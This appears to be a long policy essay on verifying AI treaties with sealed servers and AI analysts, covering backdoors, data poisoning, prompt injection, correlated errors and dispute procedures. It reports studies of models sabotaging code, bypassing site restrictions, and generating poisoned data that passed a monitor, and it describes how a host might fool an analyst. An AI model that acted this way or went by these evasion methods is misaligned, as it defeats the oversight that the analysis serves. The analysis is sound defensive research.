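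This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data, run the test and return the results, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the test. Participants found the technical detail difficult and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The trial also did not hide the AI model's structure from the researcher.

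Governments would need far longer than half an hour to approve a program that would read weapons code. They too could start with fake data. The inspecting party could develop the analyst's instructions on an invented week of logs, and the host could see how the analyst behaved before it had access to any real secrets.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect anything that was actually confidential. A second trial, in August 2026, protected confidential material from both sides. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers. NIST, the American standards agency, has also arranged to use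 OpenMined's software for AI evaluations.

According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's reason for keeping the questions secret is that a model can score too well if it has seen them beforehand. An inspecting party has the same reason to hide its tests from the host. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) warns that a state that knew the tests could prepare computations that pass them while defeating their purpose. Harack thinks the approach used in the 2024 trial is ready for wide use on commercial AI, though not necessarily for state secrets.

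In both trials, the two sides approved a program that examined an AI model. The trials are therefore good evidence that wary organisations can agree on a shared computation, but they provide little evidence about using AI as the examiner. Scher and Thiergart suggest using AI as both examiner and subject. Rival countries could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that experiments directly on a secret AI model, which would require more access than either country would give the other's experts.

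### A classifier that one country writes and another runs

In another of Scher and Thiergart's designs, country X writes a classifier that country Y has to run on all inputs and outputs of its AI models, and only country X knows what the classifier looks for. If an agreement banned the use of AI to design biological weapons, the classifier would check each request and answer, and send back only "permitted" or "not permitted". Country X would hide the workings and verdicts from country Y to make the classifier harder to evade. A committee from several countries could examine suspicious cases on computers without outside connections.

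Scher and Thiergart expected the classifier to add less than 10% to the cost of running the models. It would also have to check every request, which might require chips that do not process a batch until the classifier has checked it. Clear rules would help. "Nothing about cybersecurity" is easier to enforce than "no offensive cyber operations", which requires a judgement about purpose.

They argue that the classifier could miss most violations and still detect a serious weapons project, because such a project would need many requests. If it caught only 5% of forbidden requests and the project needed 100, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection, but a host that found wording the classifier missed could keep using it.

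False alarms are a bigger problem. If a large fleet of chips handled 17 billion requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a million, the committee would receive 17,000 innocent cases daily, many of them private or commercially sensitive.

The classifier's verdicts could also leak information. At one bit per request, they total 17 billion bits a day, or about two gigabytes. Since country Y cannot read the program, it cannot be sure that the verdicts don't encode stolen documents. Keeping the verdicts on the site and releasing one answer a week for the whole fleet would be much safer.

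For the computing hall, the two sides could divide the secrecy differently. Both could read the analyst's program and instructions, so the host would know what it was running, and the inspecting party would keep secret only the examples it would use to test the program.

### Choosing a model that both sides can examine

Both sides can study a model only if they can get its parameters, and the developers of the most capable models keep theirs secret. But Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best models with downloadable parameters have lagged the best closed models by an average of just four months since January 2026.

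The gap may be larger on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months when the questions were public and 8 to 10 months when they were private. The evidence in a secret facility would be more like the private questions.

A few months' lag should matter little at first, since the parties would need time to test any model before trusting it. It would matter more later, because the parties would have to keep an approved model unchanged or repeat the tests, while the host could use the newest AI to fabricate convincing logs. An agreement lasting years would therefore need a procedure for replacing the model.

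The model's country of origin could also be an obstacle, because American and Chinese officials might not accept each other's models as judges of their own facilities. If the two sides used duplicate machines, each could run its own country's model. Making a model's parameters downloadable would still not rule out a backdoor, and the host could use its own copy to practise deceiving the model.

### One week in the computing hall

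Suppose the agreement has been in force for 133 weeks. Each week, the hall has performed about 9 × 10²³ operations, of which the host has declared 1.5 × 10²³ as training for a weather model and the other 7.5 × 10²³ as fluid dynamics. The signed plan for week 134 has three stages: a fixed program that checks and adds up the data, the AI analyst, and a fixed filter that releases the report.

At midnight on Sunday the sensors close their records for the week, and the host submits its list of jobs. The fixed program checks the sensors' signatures, confirms that there are no gaps, and compares the total chip-hours with the list. It then updates the running totals. The weather model has now used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (134 × 1.5 × 10²³), a fifth of the limit.

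The limit does not apply to the fluid dynamics jobs if they really are physics simulations. But if they are parts of one disguised training run, that run has now reached 134 × 7.5 × 10²³, or 1.005 × 10²⁶ operations, and the host broke the agreement this week. The server can detect this possible breach only because it has also kept a total for these jobs. Arithmetic can't show which explanation is right, so the next step in the plan is to use the AI analyst.

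The server loads a fresh copy of the model and its instructions. A random number that the two sides generated together selects some hours from the week. As in Cankaya's design, the host must produce the original data for those hours, and the server checks them against the fingerprints that the inspecting party already holds. The analyst reads the program code, the logs and the job descriptions. It finds that each fluid dynamics job begins by loading a large file that the previous job saved.

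A training run in instalments would do this, but so would a long physics simulation, so the analyst asks for the file. A simulation's file should contain quantities such as the pressure and velocity of a fluid at many points in space, while a training run's file should contain the parameters of a neural network. The host might have disguised one as the other, so the analyst writes a short program to test whether the numbers obey the equations of fluid flow. The analyst also reruns a randomly chosen part of the job to check that the result matches what the host recorded.

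| What the analyst finds | Report |
|---|---|
| The numbers obey the equations and the rerun matches | Consistent |
| The file contains a neural network, which the job has been training | Not consistent |
| The host withholds the file, or the rerun fails for no clear reason | Cannot tell |

The job could also be both fluid dynamics and neural network training. Scientists sometimes train neural networks to predict how fluids move, and a host could honestly describe such work as fluid dynamics. If the instructions define training as any repeated adjustment of a neural network's parameters, the analyst has to report "not consistent", even though the host has not tried to hide anything. If the instructions don't define training, the result may depend on which model the parties chose.

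The analyst passes its answer to the filter, and at noon on Monday the inspecting party receives one signed word. The server then wipes the logs, the code and the analyst's reasoning, and keeps only the encrypted totals and the commitments for week 135.

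## Hidden loyalties and hostile inputs

The verdict in week 134 depends on the AI analyst judging the evidence honestly. Attestation can show that the agreed model, following the agreed instructions, produced the verdict "consistent". It can't show that the model is honest, because a model with a hidden loyalty also has a valid digital fingerprint. Shumailov and colleagues don't address this problem in their design. They assume that somebody has already vetted the model for known backdoors, and that monitoring tools can stop the model if they detect an attack.

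The inspecting party worries that a model with hidden loyalties would clear a guilty host, while the host worries that such a model would spy on it, perhaps by using a false accusation as a signal.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A *backdoor* is a hidden feature, like the hidden switch in a warhead detector, that changes a model's answer when the input contains a secret trigger. The host supplies most of the evidence, so a host that knew the trigger could put it in a log file whenever it needed a clean report.

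Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the trigger by accident. If the trigger were a particular 40-bit pattern, a million random test cases would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits in any application to get whatever answer it wants from the model, so it could sell approvals.

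One proof covers the case where a bank can submit applications to a model and see its answers but can't look inside it. An attacker can add a backdoor to any model by adding a check for a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. As long as nobody can forge signatures, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone create new ones.

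The parties in the computing hall could also examine the model's parameters, and might notice a signature check there. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for certain simple networks. The attacker uses the standard training method and honest data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Even a tester who has the complete network and its training data can't distinguish the tampered network from a clean one without solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

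This stronger proof shows that someone can read all of a model's parameters and still miss a backdoor. It does not cover large language models, so it leaves open whether a backdoor in the AI analyst could be detected.

### Recovering a trigger, or removing it unseen

How an attacker plants a backdoor affects how well it can be hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If those examples can teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with a similar set of examples can train another model to recognise it too.

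Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacked models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger followed a rule designed to be very hard to learn, neither set of models did better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko obtained some by searching the attacked model for text that set off the backdoor. This worked well enough when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but usually failed with ten. These backdoors were easy to recognise because they made the model print a fixed, hostile phrase. A backdoor in the hall's analyst would be harder to recognise, because it would make the analyst answer "consistent", as an honest analyst would in most weeks.

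Another approach is to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the principle with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*).

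The random number cancels out, but the program never sees the original question, so an attacker can't make it fail on that question in particular. The three calculations are all correct together about 61% of the time. Repeating the process 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the correct sum about 99% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers closely follow certain fairly simple mathematical functions. No such function is known for deciding whether a job is a disguised training run. Adding random noise to the evidence would be easier, but an attacker who expects the noise can design the backdoor to work despite it.

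### What screening can miss

If training data can carry a backdoor, the parties will want to screen it, but two experiments from late 2026 suggest that screening is less reliable than it might seem.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce training examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen real training data. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by presenting the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play.

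The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. Two rival governments would face much the same situation if both knew how they would screen the data.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that data that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. In one experiment, a model trained on a small poisoned dataset behaved normally. When the researchers added a large amount of clean data of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user's message contained a certain name, and never otherwise. None of the training examples contained German.

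Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all involve both the same task and the same trigger, so the model can't tell from these alone which of the two goes with the unusual behaviour. The clean examples show the task without that behaviour, which leaves the trigger. A harmful version of the experiment had a weaker effect, with misaligned answers rising from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present and staying near their normal rate when it was absent.

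These experiments mostly used two small, already trained language models, so they don't establish how large the effect would be in a leading model. But they expose a flaw in one obvious plan for building a shared model, in which each side contributes half the data and inspects the other's half. Both halves could pass inspection and still create a backdoor when combined.

### Models that work around restrictions

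A model can also misbehave even if nobody planned it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material while working as autonomous agents. Mislabelling would be especially serious in an AI analyst, whose job is to choose the right label.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude bypassed restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the practical impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)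 reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In a September assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and never hid what they had done. Excessive persistence explains the incidents better than a secret loyalty does, but a host might not care about the difference. If the host withheld a file and the analyst found another way to open it, the host would regard that as espionage.

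The safest response is to remove the access, as Anthropic did, rather than rely on the model to respect a rule. In the hall, a fixed program could copy the permitted records into a sealed workspace with no connection to the host's other systems. The analyst could request more records, but the program would release them only if the signed plan allowed it.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

In *prompt injection*, text in the material a model is studying acts as an instruction to it. A language model receives its real instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. For example, the hall's program code might contain a comment that inspectors have already approved the job and no further checks are needed.

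A good model should ignore anything that crude, but a host could use something subtler. The filter on the report would not help, because "consistent" is one of the permitted words.

The designers of the auditor-in-a-box prototype suggest using detectors to look for injected instructions. A party flagged by mistake could appeal, and one that had tried to manipulate the model might be sued. The threat of a lawsuit could deter a company, but a state already breaking a treaty would worry less about being caught breaking a second rule.

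Detectors would also raise false alarms in the hall. If the host's engineers use AI to write code, their files will be full of legitimate instructions to AI models. If a detector flagged all of them, the usual report would be "cannot tell".

The signed plan could instead make the analysis depend less on text. A fixed program could remove comments from the code before the analyst reads it, although this would also remove honest programmers' explanations of what they are doing. The plan could also require certain tests, such as the equation check and the rerun from week 134. If the fixed program always ran these tests, and the filter released "consistent" only when the job passed, the host could not use comments to persuade the analyst to skip them and would have to fake the physics as well as the description.

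### An open model or a hidden one

The parties also have to decide whether the host should have a copy of the model. With a copy, the host can check that the model isn't designed to spy on it, but it can also privately practise deceiving the model.

The auditor-in-a-box designers chose an open model and acknowledge this problem. They argue that prompt injection seldom works reliably on the first attempt, so practice helps. Suppose one disguise in 100,000 would fool the analyst. A host that could test a million disguises on its own computers would expect to find about ten that worked, and could save the best for the real inspection.

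If the model were hidden, the host could learn only from the weekly reports. It would have 52 attempts a year, which together would have about a 0.05% chance of success, and each failure could lead to a report of "not consistent".

Shumailov and colleagues argue that users can fully verify what is running on a protected server only if they can see the model and the software around it, which favours open models. But they warn that open models let adversaries prepare deceptive inputs offline, and so may not be the better choice.

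The main objection to a hidden model is that it may favor its maker, perhaps without anyone intending it to. According to Qureshi's notes on an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. An AI analyst built by the inspecting state might similarly lean against a rival in borderline cases, and the host would have no copy of the model to test for this bias.

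The reader who raised the false-accusation problem with the auditor-in-a-box proposal thought a hidden model might still be acceptable, as long as the regulator trusted it. Scher and Thiergart would hide the classifier that monitors requests to a rival's AI models, but they want countries to design the evaluations bot together, so that each can be confident it has no backdoor for leaking secrets. This division is sensible because the bot would have much deeper access than the classifier. They also concede that AI models need to become harder to manipulate, and that a model capable enough for some of these tasks might not be trustworthy.

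Narrow outputs strengthen the case for a hidden model more than for an open one. They limit how much a disloyal analyst can reveal, but not the damage from a false "consistent", which could conceal a violation for years. However, a hidden model would have to run in the host's building. If the host broke into the server and copied the model, it could practise deceiving it in private while the inspecting party believed this was impossible.

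As a compromise, the two sides could approve several open models and draw one by lot each week, after the host had handed over its commitments. The host could still practise on all of them, but it would need evidence that could fool whichever one was drawn. For the hall, this seems better than a hidden model, since a military host is unlikely to let its weapons code be read by a program it can't examine.

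### Training and examining a model together

The two sides could also train the model together and keep a verified record of how they did it. They would agree on the data and the training program, and generate the random numbers jointly. This last step would block the attack in the stronger 2022 proof, which relies on tampering with those numbers. They would also save the model's state at regular intervals. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of the training to confirm that the record is accurate, then searching the record for obvious backdoors.

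If the record is accurate, nobody can have edited the parameters directly, so an attacker could only have planted a backdoor through the training data. Kaneko's result then gives some hope of recovering the backdoor, unless the attacker crafted the training inputs around a secret key.

The record shows what went into the model, but people still have to work out what the model learned from it. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of several sizes, however much clean data the researchers added. Finding 250 documents among the many millions used to train a capable model would be extremely difficult. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) proposes predicting misbehaviour from the training data before training begins. Editing the data based on these predictions often improved models' results on a multiple-choice test, but it was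 unclear whether the models behaved any better.

Rival governments would also have to pay for a large training run and agree on everything in it. They could save most of the cost by starting from an existing open model, but they would inherit any backdoor it already had.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, might provide another check. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises experiments in which internal features predicted and controlled misalignment. It also summarises others in which models that had become misaligned in different ways developed a similar internal pattern. If misaligned models generally share such a pattern, inspectors could look for it in any model.

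However, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general pattern of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. If they are right, the parties would have to develop and test a new check for each model they approved. A backdoor that makes the analyst report "consistent" might not involve general misalignment at all, so a check for general misalignment could miss it even if the pattern were reliable. Interpretability is worth using as an extra test, but it isn't yet a good reason to trust a model that the parties would otherwise reject.

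### Votes among models

The reader who defended hidden models also suggested using five models from five countries, with a gate that releases an answer only if at least three models support it. One disloyal model could not accuse the host alone. It could still decide the result when the other four were evenly split, so the host would remain somewhat exposed in borderline cases.

The parties could require all five models to agree before the gate released "consistent". That would make it harder for a guilty host to get a clean report, but it would also allow any one model to block a clean report for an honest host.

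A vote protects against deception only if the models have different weaknesses, and models from different countries may still share some. Developers collect much of their training text from the same public internet, so a few hundred poisoned documents there could put the same backdoor into several models. Developers also train models on the output of other models, and the German experiment shows that such output can pass on a trait that nobody can see in it. This transfer requires both models to start from the same base model, but companies in different countries often adapt the same open model. A vote among five such adaptations could therefore give no more protection than a single model.

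The parties could choose models built on different base models and trained on separately collected data, as far as developers' records allow. They could also test all the candidates on the same prepared cases and reject any two that often made the same mistakes. This test would reveal ordinary shared weaknesses, but probably not a shared backdoor.

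## Errors and disputed findings

Even an honest AI analyst on a secure server will sometimes be wrong. When it reports "not consistent", the host will probably deny the charge, whether guilty or not. The inspecting party can then say little in reply, because it has only the signed verdict and cannot show the evidence behind it.

O'Neill (1991) complained in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that arms control experts spoke of "detecting" violations as if the answer were always yes or no, when evidence is usually a matter of degree. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, limits on what inspectors see leave some uncertainty, which an agreement's domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

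### How many alarms are true

Suppose an agreement covers 500 computing halls, each of which sends a weekly report. That makes 26,000 reports a year. If the system wrongly accuses a compliant hall in 0.1% of weeks, it will raise about 26 false alarms a year. Suppose also that two of the year's reports cover a real violation, and that the system detects each with a probability of 90%. It will then raise 1.8 true alarms on average, so the chance that any given alarm is true is

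1.8 / (1.8 + 26) ≈ 6%.

A government's opinion of the host can change this figure enormously. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before × P(alarm | violation) / P(alarm | compliance).

The last fraction is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. A government that starts from the average rate of two violations in 26,000 reports will end up with a 6% probability that the host cheated. One that already thought this host had a 1% chance of cheating in any given week will end up at 90%. O'Neill points out that both are reasoning correctly from the same evidence.

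He also shows that a better system can make each alarm less believable. Suppose an improvement halves the false alarms to 13 a year, and hosts that know about it cheat only once every two years. Only about 3% of alarms are then true, because the improvement has deterred most of the cheating.

Whether to act depends on how much harm a mistake would do. By O'Neill's rule, a 6% chance justifies an accusation only if exposing a real violation would do at least 14 times as much good as accusing an innocent host would do harm. A polite question would do much less harm. Most fire alarms are false too (Scientific American, *The paradoxical math of false alarms*), but people put up with them because the inconvenience is small. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a state that doesn't know whether its partner would always cheat, always comply, or comply only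 for fear of detection. The best threshold for an alarm depends on how likely each type of partner is, and sometimes the state does best not to verify at all.

### A second check

Requiring two checks to agree would reduce false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are fully independent, both will wrongly flag the same hall in one report in a million. False alarms then fall from 26 a year to 0.03, and about 98% of alarms are real. But both checks must catch a real violation, so detection falls from 90% to 81%. Missed violations also have political consequences. Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this failure pushed governments to strengthen the inspections.

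Independence matters far more than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If each check has a false-alarm rate *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both raise a false alarm with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.001, the first term is one in a million. If ρ is 0.3, the second is about 300 in a million. In other words, once one check has raised a false alarm, the other will raise the same one about 30% of the time. For the 500 halls, the results are as follows:

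| Correlation between errors | False alarms a year | Violations detected | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 81% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 81% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 82% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 7.8 | 84% | 18% |
| 1 | 26 | 90% | 6% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations in this range. They had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Using two models from different families barely reduced how often both accepted a false statement, from 9.8% to 8.9%. These models made mistakes far more often than once in a thousand, so the correlation for a well-tested analyst could be different. But the table shows that even a correlation of 0.01 would produce ten times as many false alarms as full independence.

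Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent voters, and when all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended mathematics and programming tasks, correlations between pairs of models understate how often all the models fail at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

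A second check should work differently from the first, because a power record or a rerun of the job is less likely than another language model to share the analyst's mistakes.

The parties could also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers, which would be useful in a secret facility. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "this job trains a neural network" and "this job does not". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Depending on the dataset, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers.

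### Mistakes in reading the evidence

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be hard to achieve, especially with camera footage. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

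Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models made errors when judging positions and directions, counting objects, and dealing with partly hidden objects. An analyst counting the chips an engineer carries past a camera would have to do all of these tasks. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced one model's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by only 3 points on visual questions, compared with 42 points on mathematical and symbolic ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses in current models.

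These results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But even small error rates add up over a week. An analyst that judged each camera event correctly 97% of the time would get through a week of 100 separate events without a mistake only about 5% of the time. To keep the chance of any mistake in a week down to 0.1%, it could make only about one mistake in 100,000 events.

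The exam is further evidence that models share errors. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and mostly managed the other three. People answered about 91% of a sample of the questions correctly. In a larger set of candidate questions, they did best on the visual ones, where models did worst. For camera footage, a human reviewer is therefore a more independent second check than another model, though the reviewer will also remember what was on the screen.

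### Appeals inside the server

Under a proposal for the auditor-in-a-box prototype, the accused party could contest an alarm without revealing its evidence to the inspecting party. The reasoning is that if an alarm is false, something must exist that would show why. The accused party has a fixed time to supply that evidence, or to propose another question that both sides accept as equivalent and whose answer would clear the accused. The server judges the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, and the inspecting party can't use the appeal to widen the inquiry.

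Suppose the computing hall receives an alarm because a saved file from a fluid dynamics job failed the equation test. The host explains that its engineers had started compressing these files, and it supplies the program to unpack them. The server unpacks the file, repeats the test and corrects the report. It can only do this if it still has the week's data, so it must keep them until the appeal deadline has passed instead of wiping them on Monday.

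Appeals could make alarms much more informative. If they cleared 95% of innocent hosts and 5% of guilty ones, the 26 false alarms would fall to 1.3 and the 1.8 true ones to 1.7. An alarm that survived an appeal would be true about 57% of the time, up from 6%.

A guilty host could keep resubmitting slightly different evidence until some version was accepted. The prototype's designers would therefore add a public ledger that nobody can erase. It would list every alarm and appeal, whether the appeal succeeded, and a few words on what had changed. A long series of rejected appeals would suggest that the host was searching for a trick, since an honest host would need only an occasional correction.

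The designers are too optimistic, at least for rival states, in thinking that this procedure could settle almost any dispute and so let the auditor raise more alarms. A host with its own copy of the model could rehearse its appeal in private, and the ledger would show only the successful attempt. An honest host might have lost the records that would clear it. If the same model judges both the case and the appeal, it may make the same mistake twice, so the appeal should go to a different kind of check where possible. The ledger's summaries could also leak secrets unless the parties choose them from a short fixed list.

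### From clarification to inspection

When an appeal doesn't settle the matter, the inspecting party has to ask for more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five increasingly serious responses to ambiguous findings, which might look like this for the hall:

| Response | In the computing hall | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A joint commission asks about the flagged job | An explanation |
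| Focused investigation | The analyst studies the whole week instead of a sample | Time, and more data on the server |
| More intrusive verification | The server releases a longer report, or people read the code | Some of its secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The host turns off its chips during the investigation | Weeks of computing |
| Partial penalty | The other side withholds part of what it promised | Some of the agreement's benefits |

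The host's own employees, who already know much of the code, could read it first. Inspectors from the other side would read it last, perhaps under managed access like that at chemical plants. Focused investigations also give the host a reason to keep good records, because sloppy records lead to more investigations. Partial penalties are meant to deter a host from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one.

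The early responses place a small enough burden on halls to be used even when only 6% of alarms are true. With 26 false alarms a year among 500 halls, an honest hall would have to answer one about every 19 years. Opening the code on the same evidence would be a mistake and would reward an inspecting party that had arranged a false alarm to gain access. The agreement should therefore specify in advance which findings justify each step.

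### North Korea and the plutonium that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process and found them inconsistent. Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The samples indicated undeclared plutonium, but inspectors could not tell from them whether it amounted to a few grams, which would hardly matter, or several kilograms, enough for a bomb.

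Separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so further waste could have settled the question. In September 1992 North Korea let officials into a building that it said had one storey. Satellite pictures from the United States, taken during construction, later showed a lower storey hidden by landscaping. At a second site, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it.

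The agency asked to take samples at both places. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea refused because the sites were military and the agency was using another country's information. Blix offered arrangements to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. In February 1993 he formally demanded a special inspection and showed the pictures in a closed session to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had breached its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

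The Board found that North Korea had denied access, and that the agency was therefore "not able to verify" that no diversion had taken place. It did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium or made a bomb. The inspection agreement let the Board report that it could not rule out diversion, without finding that any had occurred, once the state had had every reasonable chance to provide reassurance. Either side could take most other disputes to a three-member tribunal, but not this finding.

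Even so, nobody resolved the original discrepancy. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that in 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from determining the fuel's history. A deal with the United States later that year froze the main facilities, but 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key questions. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December 2002.

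The Board's members could look at a picture of a buried storey and judge for themselves. They would have been in a much weaker position if a sealed server had reported only "not consistent". For the computing halls, the server could keep the evidence behind each alarm in an encrypted file that would open only with keys from both sides. If the dispute became serious, a small closed panel could then examine the file. The host could withhold its key, but other governments would see that it had refused.

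### When the report is "cannot tell"

A failed meter, mismatched results from duplicate machines and a host that withholds a file could all lead to the same report, "cannot tell". The parties could distinguish deliberate refusal from the other causes by adding a fourth permitted answer, "access refused", which would let each report carry slightly more information. A fixed program could give that answer whenever the host missed a deadline for supplying a file.

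The analyst may answer "cannot tell" too rarely. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. The signed plan could require the server to run the analysis several times with slightly different wording and report "cannot tell" if the answers differed. This would catch only some mistakes, because about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they got wrong every time. The other half came from questions they sometimes got right.

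The parties also need a limit on how often a host may receive this answer. Suppose honest halls get it in 2% of weeks, about once a year. If five in a year triggered an investigation, about two of the 500 halls would reach that number by chance each year. Raising the trigger to six would reduce this to about one hall every three years, but a cheating host could then have five unexplained weeks a year without triggering an investigation. At full capacity, the hall in the running example could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in those weeks, an eighth of the limit on a training run.

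If the rule limits how much computing a host may do, the server could count all unexplained computing towards the limit until the host accounted for it. A host would then gain nothing by breaking a sensor. This would not work for a ban on a single act, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, because one unexplained day might be enough to carry it out. Under such a ban, even the first refusal of access should count as serious.

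*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that inspectors may also treat refusal as a sign of a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. When "cannot tell" findings reach the agreed limit, a focused investigation should start automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. A joint commission could then decide whether the cause was bad luck, carelessness or obstruction. If its members split along national lines, an international agreement could send the case to a body like the IAEA's Board. Without such a body, two rival states would each have to decide for themselves.

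## The argument that confidential verification would make more agreements possible

Procedures for disputes matter only if two sides sign an agreement in the first place. Supporters of on-site analysis expect it to help with that too, by making states willing to sign agreements they now refuse. Their argument has four premises, and all four have to hold for any given agreement:

1. Some agreements fail because adequate inspection would expose too much.
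2. On-site analysis with restricted reports can reduce the exposure without losing detection.
3. Rivals would accept the system.
4. The gain would outweigh the new dangers.

### Whether exposure is what prevents agreements

The best support for the idea that exposure prevents agreements is the theory of Coe and Vaynman, in which every deal needs a minimum level of monitoring and can tolerate only a certain maximum. The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If we ignore the discount on future gains, a deal can deter cheating when

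[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

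Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If an attempt succeeds 20% of the time, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5% of the unsuccessful ones. If another weapon is quicker to build and attempts succeed 30% of the time, monitoring has to catch about 71%. Suppose also that inspectors who could catch more than 60% would learn enough to make an attack worthwhile for their own government. The two states could then ban the slower weapon but not the faster one. If a secure server could catch 80% while revealing no more than inspectors who catch 60%, the states could ban both.

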